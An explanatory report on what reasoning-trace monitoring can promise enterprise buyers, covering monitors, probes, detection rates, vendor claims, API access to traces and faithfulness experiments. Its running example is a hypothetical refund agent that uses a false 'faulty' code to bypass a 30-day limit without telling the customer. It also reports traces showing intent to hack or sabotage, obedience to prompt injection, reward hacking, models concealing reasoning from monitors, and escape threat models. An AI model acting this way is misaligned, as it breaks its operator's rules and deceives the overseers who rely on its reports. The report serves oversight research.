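# What Reasoning-Trace Monitoring Can and Cannot Promise Enterprise Buyers

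## How reasoning traces are produced and monitored

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer or takes an action. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). It usually looks like rough notes in which the model restates the task, tries an approach, finds a mistake, and tries another. Companies increasingly run such models as agents, which can operate software (look up an order, send an email, change a database) as well as write replies.

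Because the trace comes before the action, someone who reads it may spot a problem before it happens. A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that reads an agent's traces, its actions or both, and flags suspected misconduct. The monitor is now commonly another language model, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). "Misconduct" is meant loosely here, since monitoring as described in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) looks for plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

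A monitored agent usually involves three companies. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells the monitoring product, and the buyer deploys both and is accountable for what the agent does. Sometimes the developer is also the vendor.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent. The retailer's instructions allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, and after that only for faulty goods. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds and requires a reason code. A customer writes that a £240 coffee machine "never really worked out for us" and asks for a refund.

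Software joins the instructions, tool descriptions and customer's message into a single text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and its layers recompute these lists in turn. The intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same loop produces the reasoning trace, tool calls and answer.

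The agent looks up the order and finds that it was delivered 41 days ago. It writes in its trace that the order is eleven days past the limit, that the customer is unhappy, and that the payment system skips the date check when the reason code is "faulty". In its next tool call, it pays £240 with the code "faulty". It then answers the customer with a friendly note saying that the money will arrive within five days.

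| Reader | What it receives | What it could pick up here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Tool calls, amounts and times, often the messages too | A "faulty" refund on day 41, for whoever looks later |
| Action-only monitor | The customer's message, the tool calls and their results, the final answer | A reason code that fits the message only loosely |
| Trace monitor | The trace, usually together with everything above | The sentence about skipping the date check |
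| Probe | Activations, as the model processes the text | A high or low score, with no words attached |

A monitor has to read the log to flag a problem. A monitor that sees only actions would struggle with this case, because the customer's phrase "never really worked out" could mean that the machine broke. The trace resolves the ambiguity. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a monitor performs with the trace than without it. If the customer had written "nothing wrong with it, we just prefer tea", the uplift would have been close to zero, because the tool call alone would have revealed the problem.

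A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, built probes for models that review computer code. They averaged each layer's activations over the first 256 tokens of the trace, which gave one list of numbers per layer. They then fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to predict whether the trace contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. A vendor could train a similar probe on a few thousand refunds that people had labelled honest or dishonest. Running a probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

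These readers can be combined, and each can run before or after the payment goes out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the sequence the company uses on its own internal traffic: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

The text a buyer reads may differ from what the model wrote. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access, ordered from closest to the computation to furthest from it: the activations, the raw trace, a processed trace that the provider has summarised or filtered, and an explanation for the user. Each step away from the computation can remove or add content. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the refund case, an ordinary summary would be "checked the order and refunded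 a faulty item", which omits the one sentence that mattered.

The same paper distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. Visibility means only that some reasoning text is available to read, and it is all a buyer establishes by seeing that text. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and establishing it takes experiments. Monitorability is the degree to which a particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour from what it receives.

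### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A developer first trains a network to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting model can write fluently, and if a user asks it to think step by step, it will produce something like a trace. This older kind of trace is ordinary output, so the training that makes the model's outputs look helpful and harmless also shapes the trace.

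Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts, each a trace followed by an answer, and the program scores the answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that the token sequences in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This repeats over a very large number of problems. In the simplest form of this training, the program scores only the answer, not the trace. If double-checking sums becomes more common in the traces, it is because attempts that included it tended to end in correct answers.

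*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, points out that training that scores only the final answer treats the trace much as it treats activations. The score affects the trace only through the trace's contribution to that answer, so a trace may contain things that training has discouraged in answers, including an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likens the trace to a private space in which a person can think without punishment.

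The comparison holds only while the developer does not optimise the trace. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI describes an "ongoing commitment" to put no direct optimisation pressure on the traces of its frontier reasoning models. That commitment does not rule out indirect pressure, because training on answers can also affect the trace.

### Recall and false-positive rate

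Recall and the false-positive rate measure a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of misconduct it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,020 requests in a month and misuses the "faulty" code in 20 of them. The monitor flags 16 of the 20, a recall of 80%. It also flags 200 of the other 10,000 requests, a false-positive rate of 2%. The retailer's staff then have 216 alerts to review, and only 16 of them, fewer than one in thirteen, are real. Misuse is so rare here that even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

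Most automated monitors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alert. Suppose the retailer raises the threshold until only 50 honest refunds trigger alerts, along with 12 of the 20 dishonest ones. Reviewers now have 62 alerts, nearly a fifth of them real, and the monitor misses eight dishonest refunds instead of four. A recall figure is therefore close to useless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Accuracy alone is also close to useless, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.8% of this month's requests. Li and colleagues guard against that by counting a behaviour as monitorable only when the monitor beats a baseline on cases held back from the monitor's development.

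The tolerable number of false positives depends on what happens after the monitor flags an action. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false-positive rate can be useful if the system can easily discard the action and have the agent try again. A high rate is harder to tolerate if every flag freezes a customer's money for days.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure because it requires knowing about the misconduct the monitor missed. When AISI built a monitor to count cheating by models in its evaluations, its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. They still present the resulting counts as lower bounds. Buyers will seldom have even a set of known cases to test a monitor on. A retailer, for example, is unlikely to have a list of dishonest refunds.

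### Why a trace might give misconduct away

Korbak and colleagues offer two reasons to expect useful information in traces. They call them the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, an architecture that forces long serial reasoning to pass through the written trace. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, but a higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only through a written token, which re-enters at the bottom on the next pass. A network with eighty layers can therefore chain at most eighty layer-steps before it has to output a token and take it back in as input. For longer reasoning, the trace serves as the model's working memory.

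That establishes that the information is in the trace, but the claim that people can read it rests on a further assumption. The paper argues that people should be able to follow the trace by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words in their human meanings. It concedes that a model could in principle use the tokens with quite different meanings.

Propensity means that models often write down their intentions even when the task is easy enough that they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite traces containing "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The last comes from a prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent will read. For a company whose agent handles payments, having that sentence appear before the transfer is about the best result monitoring can provide.

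Necessity is the stronger of the two reasons. Where it applies, a model could not do the task without writing out reasoning, though the paper adds that the incriminating part might stay in the activations while the trace shows only the harmless part. Propensity is a habit, and the paper describes monitoring that relies on it as "not generally robust". It also says it is unclear how much each has contributed to monitoring's success so far.

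Reasoning-trace monitoring offers weaker assurance against much enterprise misconduct. Choosing a false reason code, for example, takes one short step of reasoning, which a model can do without writing anything. When Korbak and colleagues argue that a model needs written reasoning to cause some harms, they have in mind sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, which require planning and avoiding detection over many steps. A retailer monitoring for improper refunds depends mostly on the agent's tendency to mention what it is doing, so a trace that shows no misconduct is weak evidence that the refund was proper.

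The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, takes a similar position in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It says that trace monitoring is most effective against harms that require complex reasoning and will fail to catch harms that do not. It recommends monitoring as one layer among several, describing it as "not a silver bullet." The brief is useful to buyers when a sales presentation claims more than the developers' own association does.

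Korbak and colleagues use the word "fragile" in their subtitle and describe several ways traces could stop being informative. Reinforcement learning on a larger scale could make the text less legible as English, since the score rewards right answers regardless of readability. Developers might reward the traces themselves for being short, tidy or inoffensive. Training the answers to please people may also change the traces, because the same network writes both. New architectures might let models do long reasoning in their activations, without text. They add that a model might come to recognise that someone is monitoring its trace and override the habit of writing things down.

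The Forum's four recommendations address these dangers fairly directly. Developers should publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training traces to "look nice", prefer architectures that need a written trace for serial reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature in design decisions. The second and third are qualified with "all else equal", and under the brief, other considerations may override any of the four. These are norms for developers, and buyers cannot enforce them.

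*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be in readable language, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and the trace must add something beyond what the actions already show. Some of these conditions already hold less well than they did. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

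### What developer, vendor and buyer each want from a trace

The developer wants informative traces because it relies on them to catch misbehaviour in training and in internal work. But Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for it to keep them from everyone else: other developers could train their own models on the raw text, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms for deployed models, finds that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries to customers.

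There is also a safety argument for withholding traces. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure because outside readers would create pressure to sanitise the text. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but also a benefit in letting users notice and report problems, and make no recommendation either way. The argument for withholding traces suits developers' commercial interest, which is a reason to examine it closely but does not make it wrong.

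A vendor can sell monitoring only of what the model's developer lets it read, and it earns money when buyers believe that this access is enough. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is an example of such a claim. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the full headline adds "and we can catch them at scale". The page advertises the company as well as presenting research on probes for reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. A buyer still needs to know the probes' recall and false-positive rate on its own agents.

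The buyer wants to know why a particular refund went out and to have a record to show when a customer, an auditor or a court asks. A raw trace is more useful for this than a polished summary. But the buyer also has to store these traces and perhaps disclose them, and an agent's rough notes about an irritating customer can be embarrassing. A retailer may well ask for traces that read more politely. If enough buyers ask, the developer has a commercial reason to train the model to write them that way, and Korbak and colleagues say that pressure to make traces "look safe" may break monitorability.

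## What the products claim and what they can read

A retailer that wants to catch refunds like the one on day 41 can choose among logging and tracing tools, monitors, and tools that read activations. Vendors sell all three in similar terms, such as transparency, visibility and insight into how an agent thinks. But the products read very different material, and when it comes from inside the model, the model's developer usually decides how much of it a vendor gets.

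### Logs and tracing

Agentforce Observability is a set of tools that Salesforce built into Agentforce, its platform for customer-service and sales agents. VentureBeat covered the launch in an undated report that refers to spring 2026 as a future date. The product's core is a log called the Session Tracing Data Model, which records user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, calls to language models, and guardrail checks (automatic tests of whether the agent kept to its rules). Other tools use the log to track performance, group similar requests, and identify faults in an agent's configuration.

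In software engineering, a "trace" has long meant a timed record of the steps a program took, with each step called a span. Salesforce's *Agent Observability*, an undated explainer, lists three types of record. A standard API trace shows how long a call to an outside service took and whether it succeeded. A tool-call span shows that the agent used a capability such as searching a database. A reasoning span holds the "thought" steps the model takes before it decides on an action. Only reasoning spans contain anything like a reasoning trace, so a product could offer complete tracing in the engineering sense without including any reasoning text.

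In the refund case, the log would show that the agent looked up the order, received a delivery date 41 days in the past, and then called the payment tool with £240 and the code "faulty". These entries are good evidence because the software around the model writes them as the calls happen, so they don't depend on the model's account of itself, and the retailer can check them against its payment records. Their order also shows that the agent had the delivery date before it paid, which rules out a failed lookup as the cause. The log can't settle whether the agent took the customer to mean that the machine was broken.

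Companies can get much of what they want from these tools from a log, without knowing what happened inside the model. An executive at Adecco, a recruitment company, said early testing showed how its agent handled candidates who didn't want to answer questions their CVs already covered. The chief technology officer of 1-800Accountant, whose agents answer tax queries, said the product had helped the company find performance gaps and set up guardrails.

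Salesforce goes further in its marketing, where it says that observability "exposes the cognitive process: tool calls, retrieved context, reflection steps, and decision branches". Gary Lerhaupt, the Salesforce vice president in charge of the product, told VentureBeat that it captures "the full telemetry and reasoning behind every agentic interaction". Software outside the model can record tool calls and retrieved context exactly, but it can record reflection steps only if the model wrote them down and somebody passed the text on. Salesforce calls reasoning spans the most critical type because "fluent but flawed output can mask failure". That warning is fair for answers, but it also applies to the reasoning, which the same model writes just as fluently.

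Dynatrace's *AI observability 101*, also undated, claims that "Full-stack tracing explains AI outputs". The next sentence makes the narrower claim that the traces map dependencies among models, agent frameworks, and the retrieval systems that fetch documents for a model to use. Such a map explains some outputs. If a support agent quotes last year's returns policy, the trace may show that the retrieval system fetched last year's document, which is all the explanation an engineer needs. It would not explain why the refund agent chose "faulty", because every component in that case worked as intended.

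### Monitors

Some monitors work without anything from the model's developer. Asymptote Labs, a New York startup, raised $5.5 million for tools that record and block risky actions by AI coding agents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*. The security company Lakera monitors everything going into the model "regardless of what LLM you're using", according to the speaker in *Lakera*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Both companies' tools work on actions and text that the buyer's systems already handle, so the buyer can test the products on its own traffic and keep them when it changes models.

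A monitor of this kind could hold every "faulty" refund after day 30 until a person approved it. That would stop the £240 payment, but it would also delay refunds to customers whose machines really had broken.

Trace monitors are appealing because reading the reasoning as well might separate the two groups. Salesforce describes most of the parts needed to build one. The log includes reasoning spans, and people or other language models grade the agent's outputs in an evaluation phase. A grader that also read the reasoning spans would be a trace monitor. Salesforce says its audit trail lets developers "identify and mitigate harmful behaviors, security vulnerabilities, or prompt injections" before they grow into larger problems.

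How well such a monitor could work depends on what the reasoning spans contain. OpenAI can give the raw trace to the monitors it runs on its own internal traffic. A vendor whose customers use OpenAI's models through the API (the interface their software uses to call the model) can use only what the API returns, which never includes the raw trace.

### Tools that read activations

Realm Labs, a Californian startup, sells Prism, a product that it says watches the model's internals. The Realm quotations here come from NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile by another security company, so a buyer should check the wording with Realm before relying on it. In an October 2025 blog post, Realm wrote, "We identify regions in the LLM where harmful information is stored". The product then watches for queries that make the model use those regions. Realm argues that this is hard to evade because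 nobody can extract harmful information without triggering the part of the model that holds it. In a white paper, Realm criticises tools that capture only inputs and outputs, and claims that "Only internal observability shows WHY".

Prism's promotional video shows a chat window beside a panel of scores. When the demonstrator types "I want to kill a child", the scores for violence, self-harm and refusal jump. When the demonstrator adds "process", making the sentence about stopping a computer program, the scores drop. A filter that searched for violent words would have trouble telling the two sentences apart, but a second language model reading the same text probably wouldn't. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that Prism costs little to run than that a buyer needs activations to distinguish the sentences.

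Realm lists four ways to deploy Prism. It can analyse past conversations in batches, run beside a live agent, block or redirect queries, or serve as a hosted endpoint for any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). NSFOCUS thinks the batch mode probably reruns the model to reproduce its activations, which an ordinary log wouldn't contain.

NSFOCUS also found that in most of its public documents, Realm argues that internal observability is important and gives little detail about the implementation. NSFOCUS speculates that Prism builds on a 2024 finding that one direction in a model's activations largely determines whether the model refuses a request. If so, a score such as "refusal" could measure how far the activations point along that direction, much as a probe does.

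Realm has reported one public test, in which more than 100 people made over 2,000 attempts to break a chatbot with four layers of defence. By 17 October 2025, nobody had beaten the fourth layer. The title of Realm's post about the test names a different product, Realm Guard, so the result may not apply to Prism. The test also can't produce a false-positive rate, because every participant was an attacker.

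Guide Labs instead sells access to a model that it designed to be interpretable. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) calls Clarity "the first inherently interpretable AI platform" and criticises competitors for adding interpretability after the fact. Clarity runs on the company's own Steerling-8B, so a retailer would have to move its refund agent to that model before any of the claims applied. Plant and Guo describe the product as a research preview, open by invitation.

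### Four tiers of access

Li and colleagues number their four tiers of access outwards from the computation. Tier I is internal computation, which covers activations and attention patterns (numbers that set how much the model draws on each earlier token). Tier II is the raw trace, Tier III is the processed trace, and Tier IV is the explanation for the user.

The line "refunded a faulty item" on the retailer's dashboard is Tier IV text. Li and colleagues warn that a provider may write such text for clarity, policy compliance or persuasion instead of fidelity to the reasoning. Tool calls are outside this scale. They are the agent's actions, and a log can record them completely without access to its reasoning.

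Vendors don't always distinguish between the tiers. Realm's white paper, as NSFOCUS summarises it, divides observability into five layers and puts attention patterns, the internal chain of thought and token probabilities in the same layer. These are quite different requests for a buyer to make, because attention patterns belong to Tier I and require access to the running model, whereas the chain of thought is text that a provider can release in full, in summary or not at all.

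The tiers also limit which research a vendor can cite. Li and colleagues argue that evidence from one tier does not necessarily apply to another. A study in which a monitor did well on raw traces is therefore weak support for a product that reads summaries, even if both use the same monitor.

### What a paying customer receives

Developers are clearer than many vendors about what they release. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Customers can receive either a summary or no reasoning text. Newer models return an empty text field by default, unless the customer requests summaries. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.

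The customer pays for all the reasoning tokens in either case. It also receives the full reasoning in encrypted form. Its software sends this back with later requests so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A retailer could store everything its agent wrote about the coffee machine but be unable to read it. Anthropic may also withhold passages for safety reasons, returning an encrypted block with no readable text.

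Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls, short notes that tell the person watching what the agent has found and what it will do next. When a customer turns on reasoning summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as the summaries, and Anthropic says the customer can't tell them apart. A monitor may then mistake a note written for an audience for a summary of the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic is testing a setting that returns only the progress updates, which would suit a status display but be a poor basis for monitoring.

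There may also be no reasoning to summarise, because Claude models in adaptive mode can skip reasoning on simple requests. A routine refund might well count as simple.

OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes similar terms. Customers get a reasoning summary only if they ask for one, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. In some configurations, the API also returns encrypted reasoning for the customer to send back.

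The guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. It is headed "Answering a simple question" and written in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"). Someone who saw this text on a dashboard could easily mistake it for the model's own notes.

OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens behind each response, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A buyer can compare that number with the length of the summary. If 8,000 tokens of reasoning are summarized in 80 words, the summary omits nearly all of the text, but the buyer can't tell from the ratio whether the omitted text mattered.

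Google's terms follow the same pattern, at least for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a newer interface that presents the model's reasoning as "thought" steps. According to the Korean edition, *Gemini가 생각 중*, each step has a mandatory field that holds an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning state. A second field holds a summary, which can be empty depending on the customer's settings and on whether the model reasoned enough to summarise. Google defines these summaries as "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts". A buyer using Gemini 4 would need to check whether the same rules apply.

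Customers once had more access to models' thinking. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. In an older guide, *extended thinking*, Anthropic told customers who needed the full thinking output of Claude 4 models, "in rare cases", to contact its sales team. A large buyer could ask whether any such arrangement still exists. The switch to summaries also shows that a monitoring product can become weaker even if its vendor changes nothing. A monitor that read raw traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been reading summaries after an upgrade to Claude 4, and its dashboard may well have looked the same.

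### Why developers withhold raw traces

Competition is one reason Davies and Bearman gave for keeping traces private, and the API rules reflect it. Long worked reasoning is valuable for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to a different family of models, a less capable model or another organisation's account, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". Anthropic gives a broader reason, saying that summaries provide the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse".

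These rules also keep a vendor from getting the raw trace by instructing the agent to repeat its reasoning in its reply. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse this request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Even if the agent complied, the reply would be shaped by the same training as any other output, and the vendor would have no raw trace to compare it with.

Experiments are needed to show whether a summary is good enough for monitoring. Anthropic says its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the model's thinking, but a summary could do that and still omit the sentence about the date check. Li and colleagues list things a summary might remove or add, but they left testing those effects to future work. Their own experiments used activations and raw traces.

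A vendor could run the comparison itself. It would collect raw traces from an open-weight model, including some that contain known misconduct, have another model summarise them, and run the same monitor on both versions. The difference in recall, at the same false-positive rate, would measure how much summarising reduces detection. The result would hold only for that summariser, and the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use may do better or worse. But without this test, a vendor whose product reads summaries has no measurement of its own to show that it works as well as one that reads raw traces.

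### Open-weight models

A buyer that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can read every reasoning token and every activation. Li and colleagues worked this way with three open-weight reasoning models from the DeepSeek and QwQ families. OpenAI's models also differ in access depending on whether they are open-weight. According to *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the raw reasoning text field in the API specification gives full access for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

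Activation tools mostly depend on this kind of access. NSFOCUS judges that Prism probably suits open models, or customers with high levels of authorisation, and that connecting it to a closed third-party model could be difficult. If the retailer's refund agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the activations are on machines that neither the retailer nor Realm controls. The retailer should ask whether such a tool can run on its agent before assessing how well the tool works.

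Open weights give access to a model's activations and raw traces, but interpreting them takes further work. Li and colleagues had both for all three models and still had to run separate experiments to find out what either one showed.

### Four properties a claim can assert

Li and colleagues add a fourth property, localizability, to visibility, faithfulness and monitorability. They also require that, for a reasoning step to be faithful, the model's activations must encode its content and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. If the refund agent writes in its trace that the machine is faulty, the statement is faithful only if the model internally represented the machine as faulty and that representation helped to produce the payment. Reading the trace more carefully can't establish this.

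Monitorability depends on both the behaviour and the monitor. A vendor can therefore claim that a particular monitor detects false reason codes better than a simple rule would, but not that an agent is monitorable in general.

Localizability means that researchers can find a compact part of the model, such as a site or a direction in its activations, and predictably change the behaviour by intervening there. This is a demanding standard because a model may perform a computation but spread it so widely that no single part controls it.

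One of the paper's two studies shows how much these properties can differ. The researchers gave a model 398 multiple-choice questions and added a line saying that an expert endorsed a wrong option. The model chose that option 112 times. On a balanced set of 22 cases, a monitor with access to the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer identified every case where the endorsement had changed the model's answer. To find where in the model the endorsement took effect, the researchers ran seven tests in which they copied activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it and measured how far this restored the right answer. No test established a site where copying helped the changed cases more than the unchanged ones.

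The behaviour was therefore easy to detect, but nobody could say where in the model it arose. Even detection did not require the trace, since a rule applied only to the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. Li and colleagues caution that the negative result may reflect the limits of their methods and does not show that the traces were unfaithful. Their other study, of security flaws in computer code, found the opposite mismatch, in which a monitor failed despite evidence that the model's activations carried the relevant reasoning.

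Some researchers confuse these properties too, not just salespeople. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Barez and others in which about a quarter of the papers on chain of thought treated written reasoning as evidence of interpretability. The rates were higher in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems.

### Three claims, sorted

When Salesforce says its product "exposes the cognitive process", it is claiming faithfulness on any ordinary reading, meaning that the displayed text matches the process. To support that claim, it would need the raw trace, access to activations, and experiments connecting the two. If the agent runs on a hosted model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the reasoning spans can contain at most a summary of the reasoning. Salesforce could still claim visibility, meaning that the product shows the logged steps and whatever reasoning text the provider released. Customers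 such as Adecco seem to have bought the product for roughly that.

Dynatrace's guide says that "AI observability detects hallucinations, malicious prompt injections, PII leakage, and more" (PII means personally identifiable information, such as a customer's home address). This is a claim about monitorability, and it requires only modest access because the relevant text passes through the buyer's own systems. An injected instruction is in the incoming text, leaked personal data is in the outgoing text, and a reviewer can check many invented statements against the documents the agent retrieved. Supporting the claim requires separate accuracy figures for each item on the list, because a monitor that reliably spots leaked addresses may be poor at spotting invented facts.

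Realm says it identifies the regions where a model stores harmful information. This is a claim about localizability, and it requires Tier I access. To support it, Realm would have to show that intervening on those regions changes the model's behaviour predictably. NSFOCUS also quotes Realm as saying that its monitoring points detect harmful information before the model outputs it, which is a claim about monitorability. A score could track harmful requests closely enough to be a useful alarm even if Realm were wrong about where the information is stored. The detection claim matters more to most buyers and is easier to test.

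The table matches each type of product to the strongest claim its access could support. The vendor would still have to do the measurements.

| Product type | Material it reads | Model access required | Strongest claim that access allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs and tracing | Tool calls, the data passed, times, messages | None beyond the buyer's own systems | The agent called these tools, with this data, in this order |
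| Action-only monitor | Inputs, outputs and tool calls | None beyond the buyer's own systems | It flags a named behaviour at a measured recall and false-positive rate |
| Monitor reading summaries | The above, plus processed traces (Tier III) | A provider that offers summaries, with the setting switched on | It flags a named behaviour at measured rates, for one model and that provider's summaries |
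| Monitor reading raw traces | The above, with raw traces (Tier II) in place of summaries | An open-weight model, or the developer's agreement | It flags a named behaviour at measured rates, with a measured uplift from the raw trace |
| Activation tool | Activations (Tier I) | An open-weight model, the vendor's own model, or the developer's agreement | Its score detects a named property at measured rates and, if intervention tests succeed, a particular part of the model influences the behaviour |

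## Testing whether a trace states what drove the answer

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by changing the prompt or the trace and seeing what happens to the answer. Most of the experiments below use ordinary questions that create no incentive for deception, so their results matter even to buyers who aren't worried about it.

### Three ways a trace can mislead

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a trace can misrepresent a model's reasoning, none of which requires intent.

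The model may have settled on an answer before it writes the trace, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. For example, the refund agent's activations may already favour paying once it has processed the customer's complaint. The agent then writes four sentences about the returns policy, but it would have paid whatever they said.

The trace may also help the model compute without describing the computation. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, so the model could do useful computation in its activations while the words are about something else.

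Finally, a trace's wording may carry information that a reader can't interpret. For example, the choice between "the customer reports" and "the customer says" could in principle record something the model uses later.

| Possible problem | Test | Result that suggests the problem | What the test cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model justifies an answer it has already settled on | Plant a cue that changes the answer, or cut the trace short | The trace omits the cue, or the answer stays the same without the rest of the trace | That a cue the trace mentions really drove the answer |
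| The text supports computation without describing it | Replace the trace with filler, such as rows of dots | The model does as well with filler as with words | That the words describe the computation, even if the model needs them |
| The wording carries hidden content | Have another model paraphrase the trace | Accuracy falls | That the plain meaning of the trace drove the answer |

### Cutting, editing and rewording

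Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from the part before the cut.

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model scored 96% with or without a trace.

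They also had a model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one algebra problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the original model carried the error through to a result of 6%. The options included the correct answer, 7.2%, but not 6%, and the model chose 4.67%. Here it was plainly using the text. The question sets ranked in nearly the same order as in the cutting test.

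Filler didn't improve accuracy on any set, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. So for this model, the benefit of traces didn't come from extra computation alone or from information hidden in their exact wording.

These results are three years old and come from a model that wrote very short traces. The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models with suitable training did benefit from filler. It also gives two reasons for caution about edits. An edited trace is text the model might never have written, so a changed answer may only show that the edit confused it. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because models often have several routes to the same result. If an edit removes the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model may still recall that the square root of 144 is 12. Paraphrasing leaves the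 order of the steps intact, so it would miss anything the order encoded.

In the 2023 results, the model relied on its trace most in the tasks it did badly without one. Many enterprise decisions, such as whether day 41 is past a 30-day limit, are much closer to the school science questions than to the algebra, so the model may rely less on its trace when making them.

A buyer can run these edits only if it can put a changed trace back into the model, which is possible with open weights but not with the encrypted reasoning that hosted services return. Planted cues are the most practical test for most buyers because they require only control of the input and some readable text.

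### Planted cues

A planted-cue test starts with a question the model has already answered. The researcher adds a cue pointing to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and asks again. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 by reordering the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, this reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 never mentioned the ordering.

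Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put an answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it and wrote a justification for it. Barez and colleagues report that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

How often a given model mentions cues depends heavily on the test. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports 32% for DeepSeek-R1. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, so a buyer should ask which cues the vendor planted and which cases it counted.

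Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they acknowledged the cue in 20.7% of trials overall. Among the models with several hundred trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are rough because they include trials in which the cue changed nothing, and because the automatic matching counted phrases as ordinary as "I see that" as acknowledgement.

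Mehta's more useful result comes from instructing models to report any hints they notice. Acknowledgement rose to 100%, but in a control with no hints, 68.2% of responses still reported one, and accuracy also fell by 15.9 percentage points. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. A buyer who adds "list everything that influenced you" to an agent's instructions will probably get longer lists that they can't trust.

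After each answer, Mehta also asked the models whether they had noticed any hints. Nearly all said yes, and Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That conclusion is shaky because the question suggested that there were hints, and the control had shown that models will report hints that don't exist.

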